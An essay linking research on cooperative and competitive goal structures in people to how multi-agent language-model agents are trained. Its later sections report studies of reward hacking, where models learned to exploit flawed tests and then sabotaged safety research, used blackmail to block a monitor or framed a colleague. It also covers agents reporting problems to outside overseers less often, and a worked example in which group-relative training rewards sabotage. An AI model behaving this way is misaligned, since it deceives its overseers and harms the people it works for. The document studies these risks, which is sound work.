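# Cooperative and Competitive Rewards: What Research on People Implies for Training AI Agents Together

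## The three goal structures and how AI agents are trained together

A goal structure is the rule that determines how one participant's reward depends on the results of the others. Psychologists distinguish three kinds. Under a cooperative structure, a participant gains when the others succeed, as when a teacher gives every member of a project team the same mark. Under a competitive structure, a participant gains when the others fail, as when a class competes for a single top mark. Under an individualistic structure, the others' results don't affect the reward, as when any student who answers eight questions out of ten correctly passes. *An Educational Psychology Success Story* (Johnson and Johnson, 2009) reports more than 1,200 studies of these structures over eleven decades.

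Many current AI systems are agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and they often work alongside other agents. A developer who trains several of them together now faces the same choice as a teacher, which is whether they share a score, compete for one, or each earn their own. The score disappears when training ends, and the tendencies that training left behind are what matter from then on.

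### Deutsch's theory

Much of the human research descends from Deutsch's (1948) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Effects of Cooperation and Competition upon Group Process*. The thesis set out a theory of cooperative and competitive structures, which appeared in a journal in 1949, and tested it on students. The United Nations Security Council was just forming at the time, and according to Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, Deutsch wanted to know what would lead its members to work together rather than against one another.

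Deutsch defines a cooperative situation as one in which a person can reach his goal, at least to some degree, only if the others can also reach theirs. In a competitive situation, one person reaching his goal keeps the others, to some degree, from reaching theirs. Later writers call these positive and negative interdependence. The individualistic structure, which has no interdependence, is not part of the thesis.

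Deutsch derived three psychological processes from the definitions. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a group writing a letter of advice, and Ben sees Ana come up with a good argument. If they share a grade, her progress is also his. He no longer needs to find that argument himself, so her action can replace his, which Deutsch called substitutability. Ben will also tend to like what she did, and some of that liking will extend to Ana herself. Deutsch called such positive or negative feeling cathexis, a term from psychoanalysis. Finally, Ben becomes more willing to follow her suggestions and let her direct his efforts, which Deutsch called inducibility.

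If the two instead compete for the grade, Ana's argument saves Ben no work, because he still needs one of his own. Deutsch expressed Ben's loss as a "rivalry ratio", Ana's distance from the goal divided by Ben's. If both start four steps away, the ratio is 1. When Ana advances two steps, it falls to one half, although Ben has not moved. He will tend to dislike what she did and resist her influence. Deutsch allowed that Ben may feel some inner conflict, since doing the opposite of what Ana does may also lead him away from the right answer.

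A classmate's mistake annoys people who share a grade with him and pleases people who compete with him for it. The same reasoning explains why people help or obstruct each other. When goals are positively linked, a person who removes an obstacle for a teammate also moves closer to his own goal, so helping becomes attractive and he will tend to do it again. The prediction that he will help again assumes that people repeat behavior that is rewarded, which is close to the principle developers use to train AI agents.

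Deutsch pointed out a gap in the derivation. The definitions describe an objective situation, but the processes depend on how people see it. Someone who doesn't notice that they are in a cooperative relation to others will not behave cooperatively. Deutsch assumed that intelligent students given simple, explicit instructions would see their situation correctly, and wrote of the "very complex and shaky assumptions" behind any prediction of this kind.

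### The experiment with student groups

Deutsch formed ten groups of five students from an introductory psychology course. Each group met for about three hours a week for six weeks. In the first week, he watched all ten discuss the same problem, rated how productive the discussions were, and paired groups with similar ratings. He then chose by coin flip which group in each pair would work cooperatively.

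For the remaining five weeks the groups differed only in their grading instructions. Every week each group solved a logic puzzle, then had fifty minutes to discuss a human relations problem, such as cheating at a college, and write recommendations. In a cooperative group all five members received the same rank, which depended on how the group compared with four other groups. In a competitive group Deutsch ranked the members against one another, from 1 for the largest contribution to 5 for the smallest. The ranks counted towards the course grade. The group or individual who did best on the puzzles was also excused from writing a term paper and automatically received the top mark for it.

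The cooperative groups coordinated more, listened better, understood one another more often and were friendlier in discussion. They also worked faster and produced better recommendations. Members of competitive groups more often blocked and attacked one another and defended themselves. Both kinds of group reported about the same interest in the work, so it is hard to attribute the differences to one side caring more.

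Substitutability showed most clearly in who did the writing. Cooperative groups often split up the letter so that several members could write at once. In competitive groups, one person usually wrote while the others either supervised closely or ignored the writing. Members also contributed more equally to the discussion in competitive groups, presumably because nobody was willing to let a rival speak for him.

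Most of the other measures are ratings, which call for more caution. Only one trained observer used each rating instrument, so Deutsch could not check whether two observers would have agreed. The observers sat about five feet from the students and almost certainly knew which kind of group they were watching. Five pairs is also a small sample. Several of the differences shrank or disappeared on the puzzles, where a member could work alone and then demonstrate the answer.

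Coleman describes the shared grade as the group's average, but Deutsch read out instructions under which each group was ranked among five. The cooperative groups were therefore competing with other groups, and their members reported a stronger wish to beat those groups than members of the competitive groups did. Deutsch defended the label "cooperative" because members' goals were still positively linked inside each group. That is a fair defense, but his evidence is about cooperation within groups that were competing with each other. A goal structure always holds between particular participants, so the same person can be in a cooperative structure with some people and a competitive one with others.

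### A weight on other people's results

A single number can express all three structures. Call it w, the weight on others, and let a participant's reward be

R = own result + w × other's result.

Suppose that agent A scores 3 on a task and agent B scores 1.

| w | Structure | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fully cooperative | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 0 | individualistic | 3 | 1 |
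| −1 | zero-sum | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

At w = 1, both receive the total, whoever earned it. At w = −1, each receives its own result minus the other's, so the two rewards always add up to zero and the game is "zero-sum". Values in between are also possible. At w = 0.5, for example, A would receive 3.5 and B 2.5. With more than two participants, the designer must replace the other's result with the sum or average of the others' results. Deutsch's competitive groups had much the same property as the bottom row, since five ranks always add up to fifteen and nobody could rise unless somebody else fell.

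The formula shows when it pays to help. Let an act of help lower one's own result by c and raise the other's by b. The reward then changes by −c + w × b, so helping pays only if

w × b > c.

Suppose a favour takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other agent 3. The helper's reward rises by 2 at w = 1, falls by 1 at w = 0 and falls by 4 at w = −1. The break-even point is w = 1/3. Even under full cooperation (w = 1), a favour that takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other agent only 0.5 lowers the helper's reward, because it lowers the total. Helping raises the helper's reward only when w times the other agent's gain exceeds the helper's loss. Biologists call the same inequality Hamilton's rule when it describes help among relatives, with relatedness in place of w.

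Harm works the same way with one sign changed. Let an act cost c and lower the other's result by h. The reward changes by −c − w × h. With w at zero or above, this can never be a gain. With a negative w, harm pays when

−w × h > c.

An act of sabotage that lowers the saboteur's own payoff by 1 and the other agent's by 3 raises the saboteur's reward by 2 at w = −1. At w = −0.2 it lowers the reward by 0.4, because the other agent's loss adds only 0.6. When an act leaves the agent's own payoff unchanged, even a slightly negative w raises its reward for harming the other agent and lowers it for helping. An agent under a slightly competitive reward therefore has a reason to keep a useful file to itself even when sharing would take no effort.

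Both rules apply to a single act whose effects are known and to which the other participant doesn't respond. When the same participants meet repeatedly, helping can benefit the helper even at w = 0, because the other may help in return.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents who can each do the other a favour face a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who must each choose whether to inform on the other or keep silent. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each participant gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Deutsch later used it to study trust. With the favour described above, which lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3, the results are as follows, with A's first and B's second.

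| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A's own result is one point higher if A refuses. B is in the same position. Two agents who care only about their own results therefore end up with 0 each, when they could have had 2 each. Adding the weight gives A's reward in every case:

| A's move and B's move | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 | w = −1 |
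|---|---|---|---|---|
| both help | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A refuses, B helps | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| A helps, B refuses | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |
| both refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A's better move is to help when w is 1 or 0.5 and to refuse when w is 0 or −1. The better move changes at w = 1/3, as the helping rule predicts. In the zero-sum column, each agent gets the same reward whether both help or both refuse, so neither is rewarded for the four points they could create together.

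With other payoffs, the best move can depend on what the other player does. In a common version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating is then the better move against a cooperator only if w exceeds 2/3, but against a defector it is better whenever w exceeds 1/4. Between those values, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. This is one reason to measure the effect of w in experiments, discussed in the section on sharing rewards, as well as to calculate it.

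### How a language model learns from reward

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The model's policy is the mapping from its current input to the probabilities of what it does next. When the tokens form commands to a tool, the model is acting as an agent.

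Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and scoring. The model attempts a task several times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. An update then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less so. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, write it, the update is an average over attempts of

(R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt).

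Here R is the attempt's reward and b is a baseline, roughly the expected reward (not the benefit b in the helping rule). The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more probable. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the baseline is their average of 0.25, the update pushes toward the successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25.

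Subtracting the group's average does not make ordinary training competitive, although it resembles grading on a curve. The attempts run separately, so none can help or hinder another, and a baseline that does not depend on an attempt's own actions leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. This argument would fail if the attempts could affect one another's results.

In multi-agent training, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The others are usually learning too, so a move that worked early in training may stop working later. If the agents share a reward, training also has to address credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed. For example, when a team's reward is above its baseline, training makes all of the team's actions more likely, including those of a member who got in the way.

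Another difference from Deutsch's groups of five students is that the agents in both multi-agent language-model systems described below are copies of one model. They share the same parameters and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far, so training the model in one role also changes its behaviour in every other role.

### Where the three structures occur

The best-known form of competitive training is self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) traces its use in games from the backgammon program TD-Gammon through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five, then applies it to reasoning in language models. Li and colleagues extended *SPIRAL*'s approach to several hundred variants of two-player text games. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0. The two rewards always average zero, so the agents could learn nothing from a joint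 score. The update therefore treats each side in turn as the learner and its opponent as part of the environment.

This training is meant to improve general reasoning, not to produce good game players. Li and colleagues measured success on thirteen tests of mathematics, knowledge and other reasoning, none of which involves beating an opponent. A small model first improved by imitating the games of a stronger model, and self-play then raised its average score from 62.5 to 64.9, a much smaller gain. So some skill learned against an opponent carries over to tasks without one. These tests cannot show whether an attitude towards opponents also carries over.

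Agent teams are an example of the cooperative structure. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists who share files and a message board. The reward is the total the organisation earns before time runs out, and every token that any member produced receives the same training signal. In the formula, this means w = 1 among up to nine agents, and the method does not estimate who contributed what. The developers also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the shared reward may not be the only cause of a habit of delegating.

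In individualistic training, the ordinary case, one model works alone on a task with its own score. This also happens inside mixed programmes; a fifth of the runs in *Avalon-M1* had a single agent. Training can also combine cooperation and competition. OpenAI Five played a video game in teams of five against five, much like Deutsch's cooperative groups.

### Behaviour and disposition

The formula predicts which behavior earns reward while a given reward scheme is in force. An agent that shares its files at w = 1 and hoards them at w = −1 is responding to an incentive, which a developer can often work out in advance. A disposition, by contrast, is a tendency that persists when the reward that produced it is absent, as when a network continues to share although sharing no longer earns anything. This definition does not assume that the network has feelings.

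Deutsch looked for such an effect and found little, although the grading rule had greatly changed how students behaved during the sessions. He had predicted that friendliness from the sessions would spread to other situations, and would spread more when the shared goals mattered more to the students. At the end he asked the students how friendly they felt towards their fellow members and whether they met outside class, and he checked whether they could spell one another's surnames. Members of cooperative groups gave slightly friendlier ratings, but the difference could easily have been chance. They had learned surnames somewhat sooner, a borderline result, and met outside class no more often than the others. Deutsch explained that the grades mattered little to busy students. With so few groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

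That result may not hold for neural networks. Training changes the parameters that produce all of a model's later behaviour, over far more episodes than fit into five afternoons. Zarov and colleagues found that their agents helped one another more as training went on. In two of three test scenarios about human oversight, the agents also became less likely to report a problem to people outside the organisation, although they almost always refused to take part in the harmful act. Under the helping rule, one possible reason is that the people outside had no share in the reward, so their w was zero, while reporting took time from a team working against a clock. Zarov and colleagues also suspect that the lack of a reward for reporting was the cause, but their experiments do not isolate it.

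An agent's disposition is harder to establish than its behaviour, because many dispositions fit the same training record. An agent that always helped its teammates at w = 1 may have learned to help whoever asks, to help copies of itself, to obey the agent in charge, or to do whatever raises the task score. These dispositions produce the same behaviour in training, but different behaviour when another company's agent asks for a customer's confidential file or a teammate proposes hiding a mistake from the customer. Disposition matters more after deployment than the behaviour rewarded in training, because the agent then faces such situations with its parameters fixed and no training reward to correct it. Finding out which disposition an agent has requires testing it without the reward and with different partners.

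## How a reward changes a person and how it changes a network

Some of psychologists' findings about goal structures in people should also hold for AI agents trained under the same structures. Whether a finding holds depends on what caused it in people.

### Payoffs, motives and meaning

Payoffs alone can explain some findings about people. For example, members of Deutsch's competitive groups rarely divided up the writing. The grading rule is enough to explain this, because a rival's paragraph saved nobody any work and might earn the rival a better rank. Any learner that comes to repeat what earns it more reward should end up doing the same, so this kind of result should carry over to a network.

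Other results depend on human motives such as enjoyment, fear of failure or self-worth. A student who has lost three class contests in a row may stop revising for the fourth, because if she loses without trying, she can still think of herself as clever. A training algorithm adjusts parameters to raise a score, and nothing in that process clearly resembles protecting a self-image.

Results can also depend on how people interpret the situation. Someone who hears the word "teammate" expects to share information before working out whether sharing will benefit them. Language models learn from a lot of text about teammates, rivals and games, so the same word may change what a model does. Results that depend on interpretation may therefore carry over to models, but only experiments on models can show whether they do.

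One way to sort findings is to check first whether the reward formula predicts them. The helping rule, for example, predicts more help as w rises, without assuming anything about feelings. If people behave differently when only the description changes and the payoffs stay the same, the cause is what the situation means to them. If an effect is strong in people who fear failure and weak in people who don't, motives are part of the cause. Many findings have more than one cause. Deutsch's cooperative groups coordinated better and were also friendlier. Payoffs can explain the coordination, but an agent could learn to coordinate just as well without anything resembling friendliness.

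Even a payoff result carries over to a model only if the model tries the behaviour during training. If no attempt ever includes sabotage, no reward can make sabotage more likely. A motive result, however, could reappear in a model through imitation. A model whose prompt records three lost games might write like a discouraged player and then play worse, because discouraged people in its training text do. The cause would then be the meaning of the prompt, and deleting the losses from it should remove the effect, although erasing a record of losses would not be enough to help a discouraged student.

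### How the two learners differ

A student in one of Deutsch's competitive groups heard the grading rule before the discussion began, so she could anticipate the ranking and change how she behaved during that discussion. When she learned her rank, she might be pleased or disappointed, and she could think about what had earned it. She might decide to talk more next week, or conclude that the grading was unfair.

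For a language model, the reward comes in only after the attempt, when the training algorithm uses it to adjust the parameters. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a very simple related method. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a person or another model ranks them, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the best one. The model need not ever receive the ranking as input. Training makes some tokens more probable, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success, though these accidental changes tend to cancel out over many attempts.

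A reward and the description of that reward therefore reach a network separately. A developer can train agents on a zero-sum reward without mentioning winning in the prompt, or describe a contest in the prompt while rewarding every agent for the joint total. The prompt affects the model's behavior immediately, but the reward affects it only after the update. Deutsch's students got the announcement and the rankings together, so his results can't show how much each contributed.

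People also start out with self-interest. Deutsch's students wanted good marks before he offered them any. A model starts out with habits from text and earlier training, and these vary widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People who play the game once cooperate about 37% of the time. Between successive versions, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Newer models have since superseded these, but a developer still can't assume that a model starts out neutral.

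Payoffs do not easily explain some of these habits. In the last round of a ten-round game, nobody can reward cooperation or punish defection later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

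Part of a model's tendency to cooperate may come from training on text alone. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites an analysis of Llama-3-8B in which the tendency was stronger before the model was trained as an assistant than after. The analysis covers only one model and one game, and the differences between companies' models suggest that later training also matters a great deal. Wherever the tendency comes from, an experimenter has to compare a model before and after training with a competitive reward to find out what the reward did.

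In a human contest, the winner and the loser are two people who remember different results, but in self-play they are often copies of the same network. When one copy beats another, the update can make the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable in their shared parameters. The next game then starts with two identical players, and neither has a record of the last result unless the developer puts it in the prompt. Because no copy builds up a history of losses, findings about people who habitually lose don't apply directly to this kind of self-play. They might apply when a developer trains several networks with separate parameters and one of them keeps losing, depending on how the algorithm handles a run of losses.

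### Group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one of the main algorithms for training language models by reinforcement. Its baseline is the average score of a group of sibling attempts at the same task, as in the earlier example, and it also divides by the spread of their scores:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The advantage replaces R − b in the update. Suppose a model writes four programs for the same task and a checker runs twenty tests on each. The mean score is 12 and the standard deviation is 5.

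| Attempt | Tests passed | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 7 | 1.4 |
| B | 13 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 11 | −1 | −0.2 |
| D | 5 | −7 | −1.4 |

Attempt C passed more than half the tests, but the update still makes the model less likely to produce it. If the other attempts in the group had scored lower, the same program would have had a positive advantage.

The arithmetic is the same as for a zero-sum reward. In a group of four, an attempt's difference from the mean is always three quarters of the gap between its own score and the average of the other three. For A, the others average 9⅔, the gap is 9⅓, and three quarters of that is 7. The siblings' average therefore has a weight of −1 relative to the attempt's own score. The training still doesn't teach rivalry, because the attempts normally run separately, so the algorithm has no sabotage to reinforce.

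That protection disappears if the attempts can affect one another. Suppose all four run on one machine, share a data file, and would each pass 12 tests without interference. Attempt A reads the file and then spends some time corrupting it, so A passes 11 tests and the others pass 6 each. A's advantage is 1.73, and the others each have an advantage of −0.58. The update makes sabotage more likely, even though A's score fell and the total dropped from 48 to 29. If A had instead spent that time leaving a hint that helped each of the others pass six more tests, the scores would be 11, 18, 18 and 18. A's advantage would be −1.73, so training would discourage leaving the hint.

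Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because it removes the size of the margin. An attempt that beats three others with equal scores gets 1.73 whether it wins by one test or by ten. A developer can avoid the problem by isolating the attempts, or by comparing each score with a baseline that the attempts cannot influence. Against a fixed baseline of 12, the saboteur's score of 11 counts as a small failure.

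Siblings are different from teammates. If a developer runs a whole team on the same task four times and compares the four totals, the members of each team share one score, and the four runs never interact. The reward rule then sets w among the teammates, and GRPO does not make them compete with each other.

If a network loses all four games in a group, every score equals the mean of −1, so GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero. The losses don't teach the network anything or make it try less. But if the reward also includes a small penalty for each token, the shortest losing attempt has the best score in the group, and training will teach the network to lose in fewer tokens. The result would look just like a student giving up, but the rewards would fully explain it.

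Jose and Stastny (2026) point out in *Shallow Beliefs* that learning stalls in the same way when every attempt succeeds. A model's starting habits therefore matter, because training can favour cooperation over defection only if a group of attempts contains some of each. If each attempt is one independent choice, a model that cooperates 1.5% of the time will produce a mixed group of four in about 6% of cases, compared with about 73% for a model that cooperates 71.5% of the time. The same cooperative reward could change the second model quickly and the first very little.

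### One game under two names

The best-known evidence that meaning affects people's behavior comes from *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). American college students and Israeli pilots played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that was called the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others, with the same payoffs. According to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which tabulates such studies, 48 people played seven rounds, and cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community label.

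People who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. They also underestimated the effect of the game's name. According to a reader's 2012 summary on the blog *grdphil*, these raters were residential assistants at Stanford and the pilots' own instructors, and they expected the name to shift first-round cooperation by 15 to 20 points, but it shifted by at least 30 to 40. Cooperation fell over the rounds under both names but stayed higher in the Community Game.

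Later studies found smaller effects, and some found none. In the 2023 table, the gap was 18.5 points in an experiment with 448 people and 10.7 in one with 204, while a study with 52 people found a gap of 8.9 points in the opposite direction. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports another experiment, in which 188 people in Zurich divided points between themselves and a group account. People gave more under the Community label than under the Wall Street label over ten rounds, but the label made no reliable difference in a single decision. The original gap of 34.6 points is therefore probably near the top of the range, and the label doesn't always affect how people behave.

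There is better evidence that the game's name makes people expect more cooperation from others, and respond in kind, than that it makes them care more about each other. *Investigating Dishonesty* notes that the label effect in the prisoner's dilemma disappears when one player moves after the other, so that the second player no longer has to guess what the first will do. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game had the Wall Street name, the reverse of the usual result, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected from one another.

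A model can learn from text how people usually behave in something called a community. If the label works only through such expectations, it should have most influence early in training, before the reward has shaped the model's responses to its actual partners. Its effect could last longer if it also changes how much weight the model gives to a partner's result.

### Permission to cheat

In experiments on models, researchers can keep the reward fixed and change a sentence in the prompt. The best-developed example concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about certain exploits, either in its prompt or in documents it trained on beforehand, and then trained it on coding tasks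 where the exploits worked. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misbehaviour did not spread in this way.

Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it in a related way, to stop models from learning an unwanted behaviour in the first place. Across four settings, asking for the behaviour in the training prompts reduced how much of it the model learned, with little loss of the desired skills. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training worked better as inoculation. One possible reason is that when a prompt already produces the behaviour, training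 does less to change how the model behaves without that prompt.

Jose and Stastny repeated the Anthropic experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a model with openly available parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. They then measured misbehaviour in other settings, including one where the model could use blackmail to block a new AI monitoring system and another where it could frame a human colleague for a legal violation.

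Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on the combined measure across five runs. Models that learned to cheat under a prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The exploit earned the same reward under both prompts, so payoffs can't explain the difference. The permission changed what the models did in other situations after they learned the exploit, whereas Liberman and colleagues' label changed how people played the game itself. The permission result therefore bears more directly on the disposition that training leaves behind.

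The effect does not appear everywhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained several open models that learned to cheat reliably but misbehaved elsewhere only inconsistently. They also compared six prompts on one small model and found no clear benefit from giving it permission to cheat. On two of the tests, models with inoculation prompts misbehaved most often. The comparison is weak evidence against the technique, because each prompt had a single run and there was only a modest amount of misbehaviour to prevent, but it does show that the result depends on the model and the training.

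Permitting misbehaviour during training can also leave it in place under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the training answers were GPT-4.1's own, as they would be in reinforcement learning, the model behaved well under similar or opposite prompts. But under the exact training prompt, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways it had not been trained to be. When the training answers came from another model, the figure was about 22%.

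In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, models learned an unwanted persona under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could then bring the persona back. A reader would take these instructions as opposites, but the models seem to have responded partly to their similar wording. A network that appears to respond to what an instruction means may therefore sometimes be responding to how it is worded.

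Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance what reward hacking meant. Before the coding tasks, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, worse than the models trained without these documents. The documents had already raised its blackmail score before any cheating, but it still scored worse than the other models when that test was left out.

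A different set of documents worked as intended. They linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model did not have before. After learning to cheat, the model gave more answers that judged actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can undo an old one. Asking an agent whether it regards its partner as a teammate is therefore a poor way to predict how training with that partner will change it.

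All of these models trained alone, so applying the results to competition is a guess. If the guess is right, an agent that learns to hoard files in what its prompt calls a game should carry less of the habit into ordinary work than one that learns to hoard them as an office assistant.

### Whether a training reward is a payoff

Downes and colleagues, writing about social simulations that use language models as stand-ins for people, raise a more basic objection to comparing the two. Developers train most chat models partly on human ratings of their answers, and Downes and colleagues argue that the resulting reward is "not a payoff within the interaction it is simulating". Suppose such a model plays a villager who fishes in a shared lake. Its training rewarded helpful answers, and the fish it catches will not change its parameters. It can describe the villager's interests accurately without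 having any stake in the catch. On this view, when it leaves fish for its neighbours, it is following a familiar script.

To test whether lasting consequences would make a difference, researchers put 540 agents from three model families into groups of four. In each of eight periods, every agent decided how much to take from a common store. In one condition, the payoffs were only described. In another, each agent had a reserve that started at 50 and lost 20 every period, and an agent whose reserve reached zero was permanently removed. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to take at least 13.75 per period on average.

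The consequences changed the stated plans of agents from two model families. When others took little, Llama agents without a reserve planned to take 30 or more, while those with one planned to take about 18. Amazon's Nova agents shifted in the same direction, but Claude's plans did not change. Yet between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve ran out, even though the program granted every request in full and no agent's request affected the others. Of 60 Claude agents, 13 ran out, after taking an average of 13.4 per period, just under the minimum. Downes and colleagues interpret this as the agents following the story about a scarce common store and ignoring the rules that actually applied.

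That reading fits the results, but poor arithmetic could also explain them. Because the agents could not affect one another, the experiment contained no social dilemma and provides little evidence about cooperation. The agents' parameters also stayed fixed throughout, so the payoffs could influence them only as text in the prompt.

The objection is sound for experiments that give a finished model a game to play, including Affonso's. The model's behaviour there reflects its earlier habits and its reading of the prompt, so a human result that depends on payoffs may not appear. The objection fails for self-play, because the game's outcome is used to update the model. *SPIRAL* uses wins and losses this way, and *Avalon-M1* uses the organisation's earnings. The update makes winning moves more probable whether or not the network wants to win. Downes and colleagues accept that training can do what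 a prompt cannot, and they recommend training agents in games where interests partly conflict. They predict that only such agents would show a human mixture of cooperators, free riders and punishers, but their experiment did not test this.

After deployment, the parameters usually stay fixed, and payoffs are again only text in the prompt. An agent trained at w = −1 may read that it shares a score with its partner, but it will receive no reward for adapting. A developer who wants the agent to adapt could vary w between training episodes and state the current value in each prompt, so that reading the rule correctly earns reward.

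## Learning and performance under each structure

Students who share a goal usually learn more than students who compete or work alone. However, developers have improved language models' reasoning by training them in zero-sum games. These findings are compatible because much of what makes cooperation useful to students has no equivalent when a network plays against a copy of itself.

### Achievement in people

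Most of the human evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of multiple studies into one estimate. In 1981 David Johnson, Roger Johnson and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 122 studies of achievement and productivity. They expressed each difference as an effect size, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, people who cooperated scored about 0.78 standard deviations higher than either people who competed or people who worked alone. Those last two groups did not differ significantly. If scores follow a bell curve, the average cooperator did better than about 78% of the competitors.

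Johnson and colleagues also counted how often each structure did better, and cooperation rarely did worse than the alternatives. It did better than competition in 65 comparisons and worse in 8, with no difference in 36. It did better than individual work in 108 and worse in 6, with no difference in 42. This count is crude because it gives a study of twenty people as much weight as a study of a thousand.

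Some of the 122 studies used an arrangement like Deutsch's, in which group members cooperated while their group competed with other groups. This worked about as well as cooperation alone and beat individual work by 0.50 standard deviations.

Later reviews found smaller advantages. *Effects of Cooperative, Competitive, and Individualistic Learning Structures on College Student Achievement* (Hilk, 2013) pooled 231 experiments with 37,422 college and graduate students and found effects on achievement about half as large as those in the 1981 review. Among school pupils, Kyndt and colleagues (2013) found an effect size of 0.54 in favor of cooperative learning, as reported by Clearing House Unterricht (2023). But they compared it with traditional teaching, so the lessons differed as well as the rewards.

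The effects on how students get along are larger. Hilk's measures of peer relationships included how much students liked their group members and how supported they felt. Johnson and colleagues' earlier analysis of 95 studies, cited in *Effects of the Jigsaw method on student educational outcomes* (2023), also found that participants liked each other more under cooperation.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Cooperation against competition | Cooperation against individual work |
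|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, 122 studies | achievement | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hilk, 231 studies | achievement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Hilk, 231 studies | peer relationships | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Johnson and colleagues, 95 studies | liking | 0.68 | 0.55 |

*Promoting Early Adolescents' Achievement and Peer Relationships* (Roseth, Johnson and Johnson, 2008) combined 148 studies of more than 17,000 early adolescents from eleven countries. Cooperation went with higher achievement and better relationships than competitive or individualistic structures did, and under cooperation the two outcomes also rose together. Friends may help one another learn, or pupils may come to like the classmates with whom they succeed, but we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

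### Does the task matter?

Two critiques of the 1981 meta-analysis appeared the following year, one by Cotton and Cook and one by McGlynn. Cotton and Cook argued that the effect of a goal structure depends on the situation. For example, cooperation might help on a task that people can divide up but do little on one that each person has to do alone. Johnson's team re-examined the data and replied, in *Separating ideology from currently available data*, that the evidence did not support this emphasis on the situation.

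A later meta-analysis, co-written by both Johnsons, gives the critics some support. In *Does competition enhance or inhibit motor performance*, Stanne, Johnson and Johnson (1999) reviewed 64 studies of physical skills. They separated tasks in which people depend on one another's actions, such as passing a ball, from tasks that each person can do independently, such as throwing darts. Cooperation beat individual work on both kinds of task, but it beat zero-sum competition only when people depended on one another.

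Payoffs can explain this pattern. A player who has to pass the ball to a rival gains by passing it badly. Two people throwing darts at separate boards have far fewer ways to help or hinder each other, so changing the reward has less effect. The differences between Deutsch's groups were also smaller on logic puzzles, which one member could solve alone. *Relatedness as a contextual catalyst in motor learning* (2026), a paper on how people learn movements, describes the benefits of cooperation as "neither automatic nor universal".

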